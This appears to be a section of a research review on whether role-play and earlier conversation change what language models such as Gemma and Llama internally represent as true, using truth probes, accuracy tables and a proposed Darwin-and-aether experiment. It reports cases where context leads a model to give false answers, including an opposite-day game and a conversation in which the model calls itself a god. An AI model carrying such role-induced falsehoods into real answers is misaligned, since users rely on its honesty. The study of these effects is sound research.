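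Lampinen and colleagues first tested the probe with a game of "opposite day." A user asked for the opposite of every real answer, and two examples followed. In one, the model placed all the Fortune 500 companies in Antarctica. The probe's margin then became negative for unrelated science questions. Three exchanges seem unlikely to have changed what Gemma represented about physics. The researchers suspected that the probe was detecting which answer was appropriate rather than which was true, an ambiguity that Jayabahu later isolated with allies and rivals. For their main experiments, they therefore trained the probe on questions from both ordinary and opposite-day contexts, always labeled by the real facts, so that it had to find a direction that did not reverse with the game.

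The new direction still reversed in two longer conversations. In one, an AI discussed its own consciousness, and in the other, it described the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god. The margin for questions on each conversation's topic became negative, while the margin for general facts stayed about the same. Gemma's answers also changed, as seen in the percentages of correct answers.

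| Questions | No earlier conversation | After opposite day | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 11.8 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| The model's identity | 90.0 | 26.7 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 45.5 | 36.4 | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8 | not tested | not tested | 0 |

The researchers replayed both conversations from scripts as though Gemma had written them, but a version of the consciousness conversation that Gemma did take part in gave similar results. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the reading switched back and forth depending on which side the model was on. After the chakras conversation, the reading moved much of the way back when the model criticized its earlier replies in one more exchange. Because these changes are quick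 and reversible, they look like changes of role, which is how the researchers interpret them.

Stories had much less effect. When the user asked for a science fiction story and the model wrote one about a civilization inside the Sun, the readings for related questions hardly moved. A story about a language model that becomes conscious moved them somewhat more, but still far less than the conversations did. The reversal was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma, and the 4-billion-parameter version showed little change.

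Because the probe reads activations after the answer has been supplied, its readings can't show what caused an answer. In a separate experiment, the researchers steered Gemma along a different direction just before it answered. This made Gemma more likely to answer "yes" to questions about chakras when there was no earlier conversation, but more likely to answer "no" after the chakras conversation. On questions about consciousness, steering had much the same effect in both contexts.

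### Whether the two results conflict

The two papers tested different things, which may explain why they seem to disagree about whether role-play changes what a model represents as true. The most important difference is probably whether the context had discussed the claims. Darwin's system prompt never mentions the aether, so the aether is closer to Lampinen and colleagues' general facts, whose representation stayed stable, than to their questions about chakras. On this reading, the two results agree. *Not One Belief* cites further support from dialogues between two language models, where one model's assertion could shift the other's representation of whether a proposition is true.

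Where the probe is read might matter as much. A character can disagree with a statement in a user's message and still represent it accurately. But a "Yes" in the model's own reply is the character's answer, so the probe may partly measure whether the character would say it. The argument between the two copies fits this account, because the reading followed whichever side was speaking. As some evidence against it, Sturgeon and colleagues state that scoring statements in the assistant's turn made no significant difference, although the appendix they cite for this covers a different check.

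The answer to "Do you experience qualia?", a question about subjective experience, also depends on who is speaking, unlike the status of the aether, which physicists gave up long ago. If the model is playing a conscious machine, "Yes" is the correct answer for that character, so the model's answer could reverse without any change in what it represents about the world. This can't explain reversals on questions about chakras themselves, which the researchers chose partly because the answers were less ambiguous.

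Context length alone is a poor explanation, because the 32 biographical questions and answers were longer than a system prompt but produced a smaller gap at layer 56 of Llama (0.46 against 0.86). Open pretense doesn't by itself prevent a reversal either, since opposite day is obviously a game and it reversed the first probe. Based on model size, we would expect the opposite result, because Llama 3.3 70B is larger than any of the Gemma models. But the two teams used different model families, and nobody has published both tests on one model.

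### An experiment that would decide

A decisive experiment would test one model on the same claims in every condition. These could include the claim that the aether exists and other errors of Darwin's that the model correctly rejects when it has no persona. The model would see the claims in six contexts: (1) no persona; (2) the Darwin system prompt alone; (3) that prompt followed by a conversation about earthworms; (4) that prompt followed by an equally long conversation in which Darwin defends the aether; (5) a story containing the aether conversation; and (6) the aether conversation with Darwin replaced by a modern physicist who rejects the aether. In each context, the researcher would score the claims in a user message, in the model's own message, and at the model's "Yes" or "No" answer.

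| If the difference comes from | The reading should reverse |
|---|---|
| The topic under discussion | After Darwin defends the aether, wherever the probe reads, but not after the earthworms |
| The place of the reading | At the model's own "Yes" or "No", even with only the system prompt, but not in a user message |
| The length of the context | After either long conversation with Darwin |
| Claims about the speaker | For added questions such as "Are you a naturalist?", but not for the aether |
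| The model's having played the part | After the conversation in which Darwin defends the aether, but not after the story |

A probe trained only on ordinary statements and opposite day may still track what a character would say rather than what is true. The training data should therefore also include role-plays with other characters, with every statement labeled by the real facts. The researcher should then freeze the probe before testing it on the Darwin role-play. Jayabahu's results suggest reporting a newly trained probe alongside the frozen one, and checking both on ordinary facts in every context.

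Testing negated claims would help show whether the probe tracks truth or likelihood. A conversation about the aether makes both "The aether transmits light" and "The aether does not transmit light" more likely as text. Both scores should therefore rise if the probe tracks likelihood, whereas one should rise and the other fall if it tracks truth. *Social Priors* (2026) used this check on versions of Qwen3-32B trained to accept different made-up worlds. In all 12 testable cases, negating claims lowered the scores of those from a model's own world and raised the scores of those from worlds it rejected. The paper's fixed probe also still separated ordinary true and false statements well in every trained model.

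If the aether still scored as true after all these controls, the researcher would have to test whether the change persists after the role-play. The user could end the role-play and ask a modern optics problem whose answer depends on whether light needs a medium. If the model solved it correctly and the reading returned to normal, that would suggest the model had represented the claim as true only for Darwin. If the model instead used the aether in its solution, the conversation would have affected its answers outside the role as well.
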